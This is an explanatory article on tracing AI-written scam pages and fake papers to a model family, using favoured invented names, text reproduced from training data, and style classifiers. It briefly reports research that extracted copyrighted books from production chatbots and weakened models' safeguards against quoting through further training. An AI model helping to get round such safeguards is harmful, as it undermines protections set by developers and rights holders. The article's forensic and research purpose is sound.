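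Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author, and Brzozowski and Chung stress that they had not searched for her. They had, however, taken the two journal titles from papers by authors with default names, so the collection was likely to contain such names. She appears on only 77 of the 1,655 papers, or 4.7%, which is far below Sonnet 4's rate but close to the 6% of Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6. The other author names make it doubtful that one of these later versions wrote the papers. Liam Chen has 74 papers and Sofia Jensen 48, and no model used either name especially often in the probes. Eight Italian-sounding names have exactly 17 papers each, which looks like a program working through a fixed list. If so, a model may have written the list once, and Vasquez's 77 papers would count as a single sample of the names it produces.

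ResearchGate, a networking site for academics, has a profile for a "Mei-Lin Zhang" with 35 papers and no citations, on subjects from oil refineries to Linux security. One of her papers lists both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as co-authors, which would suggest that both Claude and Gemini were the source. The uploader may have used several models, one model may have learned another's common names from its training data, or somebody may have collected plausible names from the web. In any of these cases, a single name would not reliably identify the model family.

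### Whether a name can date a text

Because Claude's habits changed between versions, Brzozowski and Chung propose that names can also show when a model wrote something, but their own data make this hard to believe. Under their proposal, a page full of Vasquezes would point to Sonnet 4 and thus to the months after May 2025. Such a date would be useful to an investigator because it can tie a site to a domain registration or a payment.

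Brzozowski and Chung counted ResearchGate pages that combined two of the default surnames Vasquez, Chen, Okafor, Thorne, Petrova and Voss, and compared them with pages that combined ordinary surnames such as Ramirez, Liu and Weber. The ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month. The default surnames started at a similar level, jumped in December 2025 and reached 62 pages in April 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because it uses one page of search results for each ordinary pair and up to three for the default names, but that would hardly produce a sudden jump. All six default surnames rose in the same month, although they belong to three model families with different release dates. Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge that this rules out the release of particular models as the direct cause, and suggest that a wave of paper-writing software adopted all the names together. Yet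 they also describe the dates as a reliable guide to when models were in use, which contradicts the software explanation that the evidence favors.

Two of the papers that list Vasquez as an author are also dated October 2024, seven months before Sonnet 4 was released. Either the dates are wrong, or an earlier model was already producing the name.

Brzozowski and Chung argue that the rate fell from 66% to 6% because Anthropic noticed the habit and deliberately trained it away. They infer this from the falling rates and cite no statement or document from the company. The rates in the table also don't fall steadily. Opus went from 30% to 16%, back up to 30%, then to 23% and 10%. New training data could produce changes like these even if nobody was trying to suppress the name.

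A small experiment in Voss's *AI Names* undermines the idea further. Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each of several roles. For a software developer, it answered Marcus Chen all 100 times. The same version never produced that name in Brzozowski and Chung's 30 prompts for a single expert. Their experts were nearly all scientists and scholars, so a change of profession is apparently enough to move the rate from zero to 100%. If Anthropic did try to remove Marcus Chen from Sonnet 4.5, the attempt did not work for software developers. The protagonist's wife was Eleanor in 80 cases, and a spaceship pilot was most often Kira Voss, with 31 (the shared surname is a coincidence). Plumbers had dozens of different names, most often Mario Castellano, with 17.

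The profession that matters for fraud is usually a financial one, but neither experiment asked for a financial adviser. Brzozowski and Chung's closest prompts asked for a fictional economist and the founders of a biotech startup. The published rates for the names Vasquez and Chen are therefore a reason to test Claude, but they cannot replace that test.

### Why another study found the models alike

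Brzozowski and Chung describe a separate cast of invented names for each model family, but Hamilton and Mimno, in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, describe one cast that the models share. They gave each of four models five versions of the request "write a story", 1,000 times per version. Of the 20,000 stories, 88.3% contained at least one of 11 words, among them "Elias", "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "lighthouse". They found little difference between the models.

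That conclusion holds for the 11 words as a group. Taken one at a time, the words differ enormously, as the rates in Hamilton and Mimno's appendix show. These are occurrences per million words of story:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
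| lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

The name Elias appears about 12 times as often in Gemini's stories as in GPT's, and over a thousand times as often as in Claude's. Claude's stories count toward the 88.3% mostly because of their lighthouses, and 56% of them were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". So all four models write similar stories, but three of them each have a different name that they use most often for the character.

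Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the prompts. The open-ended prompt "Write a story" leads to fishing villages and clockmakers, whereas Brzozowski and Chung's prompts specify an expert and usually a field. Haiku 4.5 almost never wrote about Elias, Mara or Elara in its stories, but it named 23% of its invented experts Elena Vasquez. The two teams also counted different things. A full name, or a pair of full names, is far more specific than a first name such as Elias, so it is more likely to differ between models. Finally, Hamilton and Mimno tested small, cheap models, and only one of these, Haiku 4.5, also appears in Brzozowski and Chung's tests.

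Hamilton and Mimno could examine post-training data only for OLMo 3, whose data is public. The 11 words appear in 3.0% of the stories in its instruction examples, 8.0% of those in its preference data and 10.9% of those in the last stage, which uses rewards. They think other developers probably used the same preference data, which would explain why different models' stories have such similar characters. Nobody outside those companies can check this, and Hamilton and Mimno did not retrain a model without the stories to see whether the name Elias disappeared.

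In a later study, Mozo Quesada and colleagues had 20 models, none from the Claude family, write stories around the same sets of five pictured objects. In about 200 stories each, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite used the name Elias most often, for 75 characters, while Qwen 3.6 named 74 characters Elara, Google's open-weight Gemma 3 named 68 Tiber, DeepSeek V4 Flash named 23 Leo and GPT-5.4 Nano named 19 Mira. The popularity of names among real people doesn't explain these choices. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most frequent names in the stories were among the five most popular names in the countries' registers.

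Two of their results should make an investigator careful. When they showed Qwen 3.6 the five objects as a picture instead of a list of words, Elara fell from 74 to 24 and Leo became the favorite. Language had a large effect too:

| Language of the story | Most frequent name | Share of named characters |
|---|---|---|
| English | Elara | 18.0% |
| French | Leo | 16.6% |
| German | Elias | 10.0% |
| Spanish | Leo | 9.2% |

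On average, the 50 most frequent names in any two languages had only about nine in common. Elias was Gemini's most frequent name in all four languages, but Gemma's Tiber appeared only in English, apart from a few uses of Tiberius in German. If scammers wrote a prompt in Vietnamese asking for a page in English, neither the English nor the Vietnamese rates would necessarily apply.

### Names that belong to no family

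Elara Voss and Elias Thorne are the best-known default names, but they are poor evidence of which model wrote a text. In 2025, Max Read, who writes a newsletter about internet culture, found 62 books on Amazon under the name Elara Voss, including a guide to Kraków and a book recommending ivermectin for cancer. Social media accounts under the name offered stock tips. He found nobody called Elara Voss in American public records, and the earliest use of the name he could find was a character sketch from August 2023, by an account devoted to AI storytelling.

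Brzozowski and Chung assign the name Elara Voss to GPT, and their probes show it there. But Read cites reports of such names in every major family, including Claude, Gemini, Llama, DeepSeek and Grok. Voss's list of protagonists from Claude Sonnet 4.5 includes three named Elara Voss. One of the Amazon books by "Elara Voss" has a hero called Dr. Aris Thorne, the name Gemini produces most often. Read mentions that the name may come from the huge amount of online writing about video games, since World of Warcraft has a character called Lilian Voss and a Star Wars game has an Elara Dorne. Any developer that trains on the public web would have that material.

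The name Elias Thorne has a similar but more recent history. 404 Media reported in June 2026 that searches for the name had spiked early that year, and that Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini often answered "tell me a story" with stories about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers.

The name Elara Voss hardly existed before chatbots, so a stock adviser with that name is very probably a model's invention, or a copy of one, and the adviser's page is almost certainly no older than 2023. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen are ordinary names that people have had for decades, so they are weaker evidence that a model was involved. On current evidence, though, they are somewhat more useful for identifying which model it was.

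### Running a probe for a particular case

The investigator in the hypothetical case needs rates for investment-advice team pages, but nobody has published any. Measuring them takes a few hours and a modest amount in model usage fees.

The investigator should choose the markers before running any tests, because someone who chooses them after reading the answers is likely to find a model that seems to fit. Here the markers could be the full name Elena Vasquez, the full name Marcus Chen, and both names on one page. Brzozowski and Chung noticed that first names change between websites while surnames stay the same, so the investigator may want to count the surnames as well.

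The prompts should resemble what the operators probably typed. Some would ask for a whole team page for an investment-advice firm, others for four staff biographies or only names and job titles, and some should be in languages the operators may speak. The wording should vary because the investigator doesn't know the real prompt. Voss's 100 developers show the danger of relying on one prompt. Repeating a prompt 100 times gives a precise rate for that prompt but not for a slightly different one. Each request should also start a new conversation, since a model that can see its earlier answers may avoid repeating a name.

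Every candidate model has to receive the same prompts under the same settings, including the models nobody suspects, because the suspected model's rates are compared with theirs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a paper on identifying models from one-word answers, has a stricter routine that is partly worth copying. It asks each question many times in four languages at a temperature of 1.0, with fixed instructions, and converts different spellings of an answer to a single form before counting. It also limits answers to 16 tokens and turns off reasoning, which makes the results cleaner, but an investigator should skip those two restrictions because the operators presumably let the model write the page in the ordinary way. Reasoning probably makes little difference to names anyway, since Mozo Quesada and colleagues found only 0.1 to 2.6 percentage points more repetition with it on.

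The same paper points out that one set of parameters often has several labels, such as a dated version and an alias ending in "-latest". An investigator who counts two such labels as separate candidates will think two models agree when there is only one. This may have happened to Brzozowski and Chung, who mention ten GPT versions in their text but list eleven in their appendix, including a plain "gpt-4o" next to three dated versions of it. The investigator should record the exact label and date of every run, because an alias can point to a different model a month later.

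Thirty answers per model are enough to notice a name that a model produces 66% of the time, but not to compare lower rates. If a model produces a name 3 times in 30, its true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 26%. With 30 times in 300, the range narrows to between 7% and 14%. Three hundred answers, say 10 each from 30 different prompts, would be a reasonable minimum for the models still under consideration. The weight of a match is calculated separately, and the team page counts as one sample in that calculation, even if all 60 emails are signed with the same two names.

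The probe also needs to include the model versions that were available when the site went up. A site from the summer of 2025 may have been made with a model that its developer has since withdrawn, and the current version's rate can be ten times lower, as Sonnet 4.5's was compared with Sonnet 4's. Brzozowski, the lead author of *The Ghost Couple*, told 404 Media that names may soon become less accurate as markers because AI-generated pages full of them are entering every model's training data.

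If the team page had listed ordinary names that no candidate model tends to produce, the investigator would have learned very little. The operators could have chosen the names themselves or taken them from real people, as Research Gold did for some of its staff. Repetition is also fairly easy to reduce, and the best method Mozo Quesada and colleagues tried cut it by 95% on average. The lack of a default name therefore hardly lowers suspicion of a model, though finding one can raise it.

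## Searching for passages copied from training data

A name is only two words long, and an operator can easily change it. A longer passage copied from training data is far more specific, because thirty words almost never recur in the same order by accident. But models seldom copy that much in ordinary use, and most of what they copy is text that every developer has.

### How often ordinary output repeats the web

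In *Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (2024), Aerni, Rando and colleagues gave eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google 3,696 everyday writing tasks, such as a travel blog post or a recommendation letter. They did not know what the models had trained on, so they searched the answers for runs of at least 50 characters (eight to nine words) that also appeared in ten terabytes of web text from before April 2022. On average, about 7% of the text from Gemini models and just over 15% of the text from Claude 3 Opus was in these runs.

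Many of these runs were stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". Others were distinctive, like GPT-4o's "frequency of the microwaves matches the natural f", which appears on only a handful of web pages. Longer matches were much rarer. About 2.5% of answers contained a run of 100 characters, and about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. Telling Llama 3.1 models not to copy existing text cut their average overlap from around 16% to around 6%, so an operator who asks for original wording will leave fewer matches.

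Explanatory text overlapped with the web three to ten times as much as creative writing did, and the overlap reached 27% in encyclopedia articles. On a fake investment site, pages that explain how bonds or currency trading work are therefore a better place to look for copied passages than the emails. Some of the overlap with the web does not come from memory. When the models wrote news articles about events from after their training, they still matched older web text about half as often as when they wrote about events covered in their training data.

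Aerni and colleagues also checked people's writing. The typical human story, explanation or film review had no 50-character match, but film reviews averaged over 7% overlap because some reviewers plagiarized. Of 135 reviews that overlapped with the web by at least 80%, 101 copied older reviews on the same site and 21 copied other sites. Fraudsters copy too, as in Netcraft's example of two investment platforms, so if a whole page matches an older one, a person probably pasted it.

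Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, repeated the exercise with three models whose training data is public, including OLMo 3, and searched all of that data. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens, which is 35 to 40 words. The rate depended on what the models had to continue:

| Prompt | Outputs with a match of 50 tokens or more |
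|---|---|
| An everyday sentence | 0.4–0.9% |
| A sentence resembling the training data | 1.4–2.8% |
| The first 50 tokens of a training document | 9.0–13.6% |

Their high threshold was sensible because the everyday sentences, none of which appeared whole in the training data, still shared runs of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average. The longest shared run among all the prompts was 49 tokens. Barmina and colleagues cite another result from *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, the study that tested OLMo 2 on 10-token passages. With 50-token passages, the model completed 0.74% of those it had seen and 0.02% of those it hadn't, a ratio of 37, compared with about four for 10-token passages.

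If the rates for everyday sentences applied to the 60 emails in the invented case, the chance that at least one contained a long copied passage would be between 21% and 42%. The true chance is probably lower, since the emails are shorter than many of the outputs in the experiment. Barmina and colleagues tested only base models, and warn that post-training could raise or lower the rate. *Mimir* (2026), which used a similar method on a model with under two billion parameters, found only two matches of 50 tokens or more in tests with 1,000 ordinary prompts.

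The long matches are also mostly the wrong kind of text for tracing fraud. Barmina and colleagues found software licenses, code, templated web pages and Bible passages. The closest equivalent in a scam email would be a risk warning or privacy notice, which the operators could have copied from any broker's website.

### What makes a model memorize a passage

Repetition in the training data is the main cause of memorization. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) compared passages that a model memorized during fine-tuning with others that were about equally hard for the model at the start. The memorized passages overlapped much more with the rest of the data. In one group of mathematical web pages, the median overlap was about 4,700 for memorized passages and 35 for the others.

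The exception was a collection of emails from the energy company Enron. In these emails, the passages that one model had not memorized shared more eight-token runs with the rest of the data than the memorized ones did, probably because so many of the emails contained the same headers and disclaimers. The usual pattern returned when the researchers counted runs of 32 tokens instead. Short matches between business emails are therefore very weak evidence of copying.

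Memorization also depends on model size. Chen, Han and Miyao (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, tested 20 models from six open families. They gave each model 32 tokens of its own training data and counted the passage as memorized if the model produced the next 32 exactly. Within a family, the rate rose steadily with the number of parameters, and larger models also memorized rarer text. Between families, the rate differed by as much as 100 times. StarCoder, which was trained only on program code, had the highest rate, at nearly 10%. Code is easy to memorize, so the gap between families is probably smaller for ordinary prose. In the Pythia family, about three-quarters of the memorized passages were code or other strictly structured text, and less than a tenth were free prose.

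Passages with unusual wording also seem more likely to be memorized. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained a tiny model on 65,536 pieces of English text and found that it typically memorized the documents with the rarest words best. Of the 20 most memorized, 17 contained words in other languages, such as Japanese or Hebrew. A commercial model is thousands of times larger, so this evidence is only suggestive.

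These findings create a problem for the investigator, because models from every developer may have memorized a passage that many websites repeat, while hardly any model will have memorized one that appears on only a few.

### What different models retain from the same books

Researchers have studied books more closely than other texts because of the copyright lawsuits against AI companies. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 books. They measured how much of each book a model would reproduce when given 50 tokens and asked for the next 50. The table shows the share of each of two novels that three models would reproduce with a probability of at least 1%. All three were trained on Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that includes both novels.

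| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 1 65B | Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 25.5% | 0.4% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Models trained on the same book thus memorize very different amounts of it. Models of similar size from different developers also differed. With a lower threshold of 0.1%, Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce 49.1% of *The Alchemist*, DeepSeek V1 67B 3.9%, and Qwen 2.5 72B 5.8%.

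These figures for *The Alchemist* describe models that have just received the preceding passage of the book. A fraudster's prompt will almost never contain that passage, and nobody has measured how often each model quotes the novel in an ordinary email. So we can't conclude from these figures that a long quotation from the novel is about ten times as probable from Llama as from DeepSeek.

The best-known passages are the least useful for tracing text to a particular model, because models from different developers can memorize the same ones. The seven largest models in the study came from several developers, and all of them had memorized the same two parts of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, which contain quotations that recur across the web. Microsoft's Phi 4 did not train on whole copyrighted books but could still reproduce parts of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Those parts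 were famous quotations in the book, including one from the King James Bible and one from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama.

Commercial models appear to differ even more. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) obtained 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its figure may reflect OpenAI's safeguards more than how much of the book the model memorized. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and declined to rank the models.

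Some evidence suggests that different models memorize similar text. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 after further training had weakened the models' safeguards against quoting. Across 81 copyrighted books, the three models reproduced similar amounts of each book, with correlations of at least 0.90, and largely the same passages. The researchers attribute this mainly to shared training data.

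By contrast, *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found no overlap between the training examples memorized by Pythia, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3, although models within the OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 families did overlap. Examples that were trivial for one family were often hard for the others. Both results could be right, since popular books are widely copied and quoted, which would make every model more likely to memorize the same passages from them. If so, an obscure passage is a better marker of a family than a famous one, though an investigator is much less likely to find it.

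### Searching for a passage

Before searching, the investigator should remove quotations, legal notices, testimonials and any text from the operators' template. The investigator should also remove phrases from the site's company description, since the operators may have pasted it into the prompt. The search should use the copy of the text in which lookalike letters have been converted to plain ones.

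The investigator then needs to find the most unusual sequences in the remaining text. A useful rule comes from *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool that compares a model's answer with its full training data. The tool multiplies together the frequencies of all the tokens in a sequence and keeps the sequences with the smallest products. Four words that each make up one in 100,000 words of text give a product of 10⁻²⁰, as do ten words that each make up one in 100, so the rule favors both length and rarity. Keeping the longest sequences instead worked less well, because the documents that contained them were less relevant to the answer.

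Multiplying the probabilities of individual words assumes that the words are independent, which makes a stock phrase look rarer than it is. "Past performance is no guarantee of future results" would score as fairly unusual, yet it appears on many financial websites. The investigator therefore has to count how often each sequence occurs.

*Infini-gram* (2024) describes a search engine for collections of trillions of tokens. It keeps a list of every position in the collection, sorted by the text that follows, so all copies of a phrase sit next to each other and the program can find them much as a reader finds a word in a dictionary. Infini-gram's documentation, *API Endpoint*, lists the 4.6 trillion tokens of training data behind one OLMo 2 model, as well as Dolma and other public collections. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a version whose index takes up 7% as much space, which makes it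 practical to search whole crawls of the web. Both find only exact matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) offers a search that tolerates replaced, added or missing words, which is useful if the operators may have edited the text. An ordinary web search is also worth running because it covers recent pages.

The next step is to check whether the passage is older than the candidate models. The collections in infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* include Common Crawl's archive for January 2025, which has about three billion documents. A passage in that archive existed by then, whatever date its page displays. If the earliest copy is from after a model's knowledge cutoff, the model can't have learned the passage from it. The web page may instead be AI-generated, or the operators may have copied the passage from it.

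Failing to find a passage in a public web archive is weak evidence that only one developer trained on it. In *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024), a Mozilla Foundation report on the web archive Common Crawl, the archive's main engineer calls the idea that it contains the entire web "absolutely not true". Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues searched two large collections derived from Common Crawl for the book passages that their three models had reproduced, and 61% were missing. All three models had memorized much the same text, so the missing passages were not exclusive to one developer. The likely source is pirated book collections that contain 80 of the study's 81 books.

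Finally, the investigator can give each candidate model the opening words of the passage and see which models complete it. As with names, this requires many runs per model. It also requires control passages, preferably similar texts written after the models' cutoffs, to show how often a model completes text it can't have seen. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues ran such a check with books published in 2025. Llama models never came close to the threshold, except on the copyright notice and popular quotations.

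Completing a passage doesn't prove that a model trained on that exact text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) removed memorized passages from the training data, trained the model again and found that it could still complete about 40% of them. When *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the experiment with a small OLMo 2 model, the share was above 60%. Many of the passages were licenses and other boilerplate, which exist in many slightly different versions. When the earlier study trained several models on the same filtered data, each completed a similar number of the removed passages but not the same ones, so the investigator should test the exact version under suspicion rather than a related model.

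A model's failure to complete a passage is also only weak evidence that the passage was not in its training data. The test works best on base models, which continue a text, but companies mostly offer chatbots, which may refuse or paraphrase. With open-weight models, the investigator can instead measure the probability the model assigns to the passage, which is the basis of membership inference.

Suppose one email in the invented case compares a bond portfolio to a row of beehives, in a 25-word sentence that also appears on a 2016 personal finance blog and 40 sites that copied it. Llama and Qwen complete the sentence, but Claude and GPT don't. This would be a modest reason to move Llama and Qwen up the candidate list. It would not rule out Claude or GPT, since their chatbots may have declined to quote the sentence, or the possibility that an operator pasted it from the blog.

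### The case of "vegetative electron microscopy"

In November 2022, a Russian chemist who writes under a pseudonym questioned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" in a published paper. No such technique exists. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, then found the phrase in several others, most by authors from Iran. The paper the chemist had questioned matched a Telegram advertisement offering authorship for sale, and its publisher, Springer Nature, retracted it in 2024. Another publisher, Elsevier, at first defended the phrase as shorthand for electron microscopy of "vegetative structures".

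Magazinov suspected that the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" stood across from "electron microscopy". Software that ignored the gap between the columns would have read the words as one phrase. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, traced the error to the scans of two articles from the 1950s, and also found a second, unrelated origin. In Farsi, the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 contained the phrase in English, apparently because of a mistranslation.

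To find out which models had learned the error, Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the 1950s articles to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the nonsense phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 produced it too. By comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl as the most likely source. In Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, Witzenberger dates the error's arrival to GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. GPT-2's size could also explain why it did not produce the phrase, since it is far smaller than GPT-3 and smaller models memorize less. This weakens the case for Common Crawl somewhat, but the result for Claude shows that the error is not limited to OpenAI's models.

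An investigator who found the phrase in a fabricated paper could therefore not tell from it whether GPT or Claude wrote the text. The phrase would not even prove that a model was involved, since the papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3, and later authors could have copied it from them. The completion test also started from the text of the original articles. Snoswell and colleagues did not measure how often a model uses the phrase when someone asks it for a new paper on, say, cellulose.

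The same difficulty affects most rare strings, because developers train on much of the same data. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which proposes a training-order test, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues found that models trained separately on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its own fine-tuned descendant. To tie a rare string to one model family, the investigator would have to show that the other developers' undisclosed data lacked it, which is seldom possible.

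## Attributing text by its style

Many scam emails contain neither a default name nor a copied passage, but investigators can still examine their style. Stylometry attributes a text to a source by measuring habits of wording, grammar and layout. Linguists studying a human suspect are limited to the letters or messages that person happened to write, but investigators of AI-generated text can generate as many comparison emails from each candidate model as they are willing to pay for.

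### How a style classifier works

*Every Model Leaves a Trace* (Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues, 2026) measured four groups of features. One group covers layout and consists of counts of words, sentences, paragraphs, headings, bullet points, punctuation marks and repeated phrases. Another covers grammar and vocabulary, including the share of function words such as "the" and "of", the average word length, and sequences of up to three parts of speech, such as an adjective followed by a noun and a verb.

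Word and character sequences record a text's wording as single words, pairs of words, and runs of three to five characters. The program gives each sequence a weight that rises with its frequency in the text and falls with the number of other texts that contain it. In a set of investment emails, "portfolio" would therefore get very little weight. Finally, an embedding is a list of 1,536 numbers that an OpenAI model computes to represent a text, mainly its meaning.

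Modarres and colleagues then trained a logistic regression classifier on texts whose source they knew. It learns one weight per feature for each candidate model. For a new text, the classifier multiplies each feature by candidate *k*'s weight for it and adds up the results to get that candidate's score, *s*ₖ. The estimated probability that candidate *k* wrote the text is exp(*s*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*s*) over all candidates. For three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the classifier picks one of the candidates even if none of them wrote the text.

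The test has to use prompts that the classifier has not seen, because otherwise the classifier could do well by recognizing the content of answers it was trained on. Modarres and colleagues gave every model the same 799 open-ended prompts, which they divided into five parts. They trained on four parts, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part.

### Telling eight model families apart

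The main test used one model from each of eight families: GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of texts that the classifier attributed correctly.

| Version of the text | Layout | Grammar and vocabulary | Word and character sequences | Embedding | All four |
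|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 52.4 | 60.7 | 80.1 | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Surface cues removed | 25.6 | 49.6 | 67.8 | 50.9 | 67.0 |
| Fully paraphrased | 48.1 | 53.3 | 68.2 | 57.8 | 71.9 |
| Paraphrased, then surface cues removed | 23.1 | 41.8 | 53.9 | 41.9 | 55.9 |

Removing surface cues meant cutting 15 words from each end of most answers and deleting all formatting, capital letters, punctuation and emojis. This weakens layout cues the most. A plain-text scam email has punctuation but no headings or bold type, so it falls somewhere between the first two rows.

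Word and character sequences do nearly as well alone as all four groups together. Word choice seems to matter more than word order. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) tested a classifier on text from five chat systems. The classifier picked the right system 97.1% of the time, and 88.9% of the time after the researchers shuffled the words of each text (cited in Żatuchin, 2026, *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations*).

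Light editing probably does little harm to attribution. The classifier of Modarres and colleagues was still right 77.9% of the time after GPT-4o mini had rewritten about a third of the sentences. Translation does much more harm. In *FDLLM*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used 90,000 English and Chinese texts to train a language model to recognize 20 older models. Polishing the texts lowered its F1, a score that combines how many of a model's texts the classifier finds with how often it is right when it names that model, by 27.3%. Translating them lowered it by 54.5%. C4ADS found that scam software often comes with a translator, so this weakness will come up in practice.

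The kind of task matters even more than editing. Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on another set with five kinds of task, 40 prompts each:

| Task | Correct attributions |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining supplied notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a supplied passage | 35.9% |

A model has much less room for its own stylistic habits when it rewords a script than when it writes investment advice from scratch. Rewording scripts is a large part of what fraudsters use models for. For example, one of the two investment platforms that Netcraft described was apparently a rewrite of the other. An accuracy of 80% or 90% in a study of open-ended prompts therefore cannot be assumed to hold for emails that an operator may have produced from a script.

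The result also varied between models. The classifier recognized all 40 of Claude Haiku 4.5's combinations of notes and 30 of its 40 rewrites, but only six of GPT-4.1's combinations and five of its rewrites. Claude's style may survive these tasks, but a classifier that answers "Claude" whenever it is unsure would produce the same pattern.

All answers to one prompt share much of their content, which hides the differences between models. An investigator who has the operator's prompt, as in the AutoBait case, can partly correct for this. Modarres and colleagues averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to a prompt and subtracted this average from each answer's embedding. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 48.8% for rewriting and from 39.4% to 53.1% for combining notes. They treat this as a diagnostic rather than a practical method, because ordinarily nobody has the other models' answers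 to the same prompt. An investigator who has recovered the prompt can generate those answers.

### Related models, and where style comes from

Style differences within a model family are smaller and less consistent. Between two Llama models, where guessing would be right half the time, accuracy ranged from 61.4% (Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters against the same version with 70 billion) to 72.1% (Llama 3.1 70B against Llama 4 Maverick). Accuracy was 94.4% for two releases of Mistral Small, 82.9% for Claude Haiku 4.5 against Claude Sonnet 4, 79.4% for GPT-4.1 against GPT-4.1 mini, and 66.7% for two releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash. An investigator who can name the family may therefore have a fair chance of naming the version for some developers but do little better than guessing for others.

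Distillation doesn't make a student model's style identical to its teacher's. Modarres and colleagues tested whether a classifier could tell teacher from student in three pairs. It scored 74.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and a student with half as many parameters, 77.9% for two sizes of Gemma 2, and 99.6% for a Mistral model and its student. After full paraphrase and the removal of surface cues, the score was still 83.1% for the Mistral pair but fell below 66% for the other two. An investigator would need samples from both models, because a classifier with samples from only the teacher could not identify the student.

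Fine-tuning changes style too. Modarres and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 mathematics examples with LoRA, a method that learns a small update to add to the original parameters without changing them. They then applied the update at strengths between 5% and 100%. Averaged over all strengths, each group of features separated the adapted Llama from the original with 58% to 60% accuracy and the adapted Qwen with 68% to 70%. Neighboring strengths were nearly impossible to tell apart. The change showed in answers to general questions, although the training examples were about arithmetic and algebra.

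The experiment compared each adapted model only with models related to it, so it doesn't show whether a classifier trained on the original Llama would still identify an altered version as Llama. An investigator would want to know this in a case like CopyCop, whose operators probably ran altered versions of Llama 3.

A model's style depends partly on its training data, but models trained on exactly the same text can still write measurably differently. Modarres and colleagues cite two studies of this effect, Suzuki, Ri and Takase's *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) and *Seedprints* (2026). Both found distinguishing signals in the output of models that differ only in details of training, such as the random starting values of their parameters or the order of the training data.

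A match in style is not evidence that a model trained on any particular document. A developer can unintentionally change a model's style by retraining it, so the comparison samples should come from the exact version under suspicion, as they should for names and copied passages.

### Asking a frontier model who wrote the text

Until recently, attribution required a trained classifier. With a single prompt, the strongest current models can now do much of what such a classifier does. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models one text at a time and asked who had written it. The models had no web access, writing samples or list of candidates.

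In tests of whether a model had written a text at all, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognized 97% of fully AI-generated texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 texts by people. The human texts came from a collection that included 657 essays by English learners, so the false accusations that Mikros reports against people writing in a second language are probably much less of a problem with these models than with older detectors. Carbon did less well on mixed texts, detecting the model's involvement about 81% of the time when a person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose.

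To test whether models can identify which model wrote a text, Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write 2,542 stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same prompts. Five frontier models then judged all the texts. The table gives the percentages of texts that each judge attributed to the right developer and to the right model.

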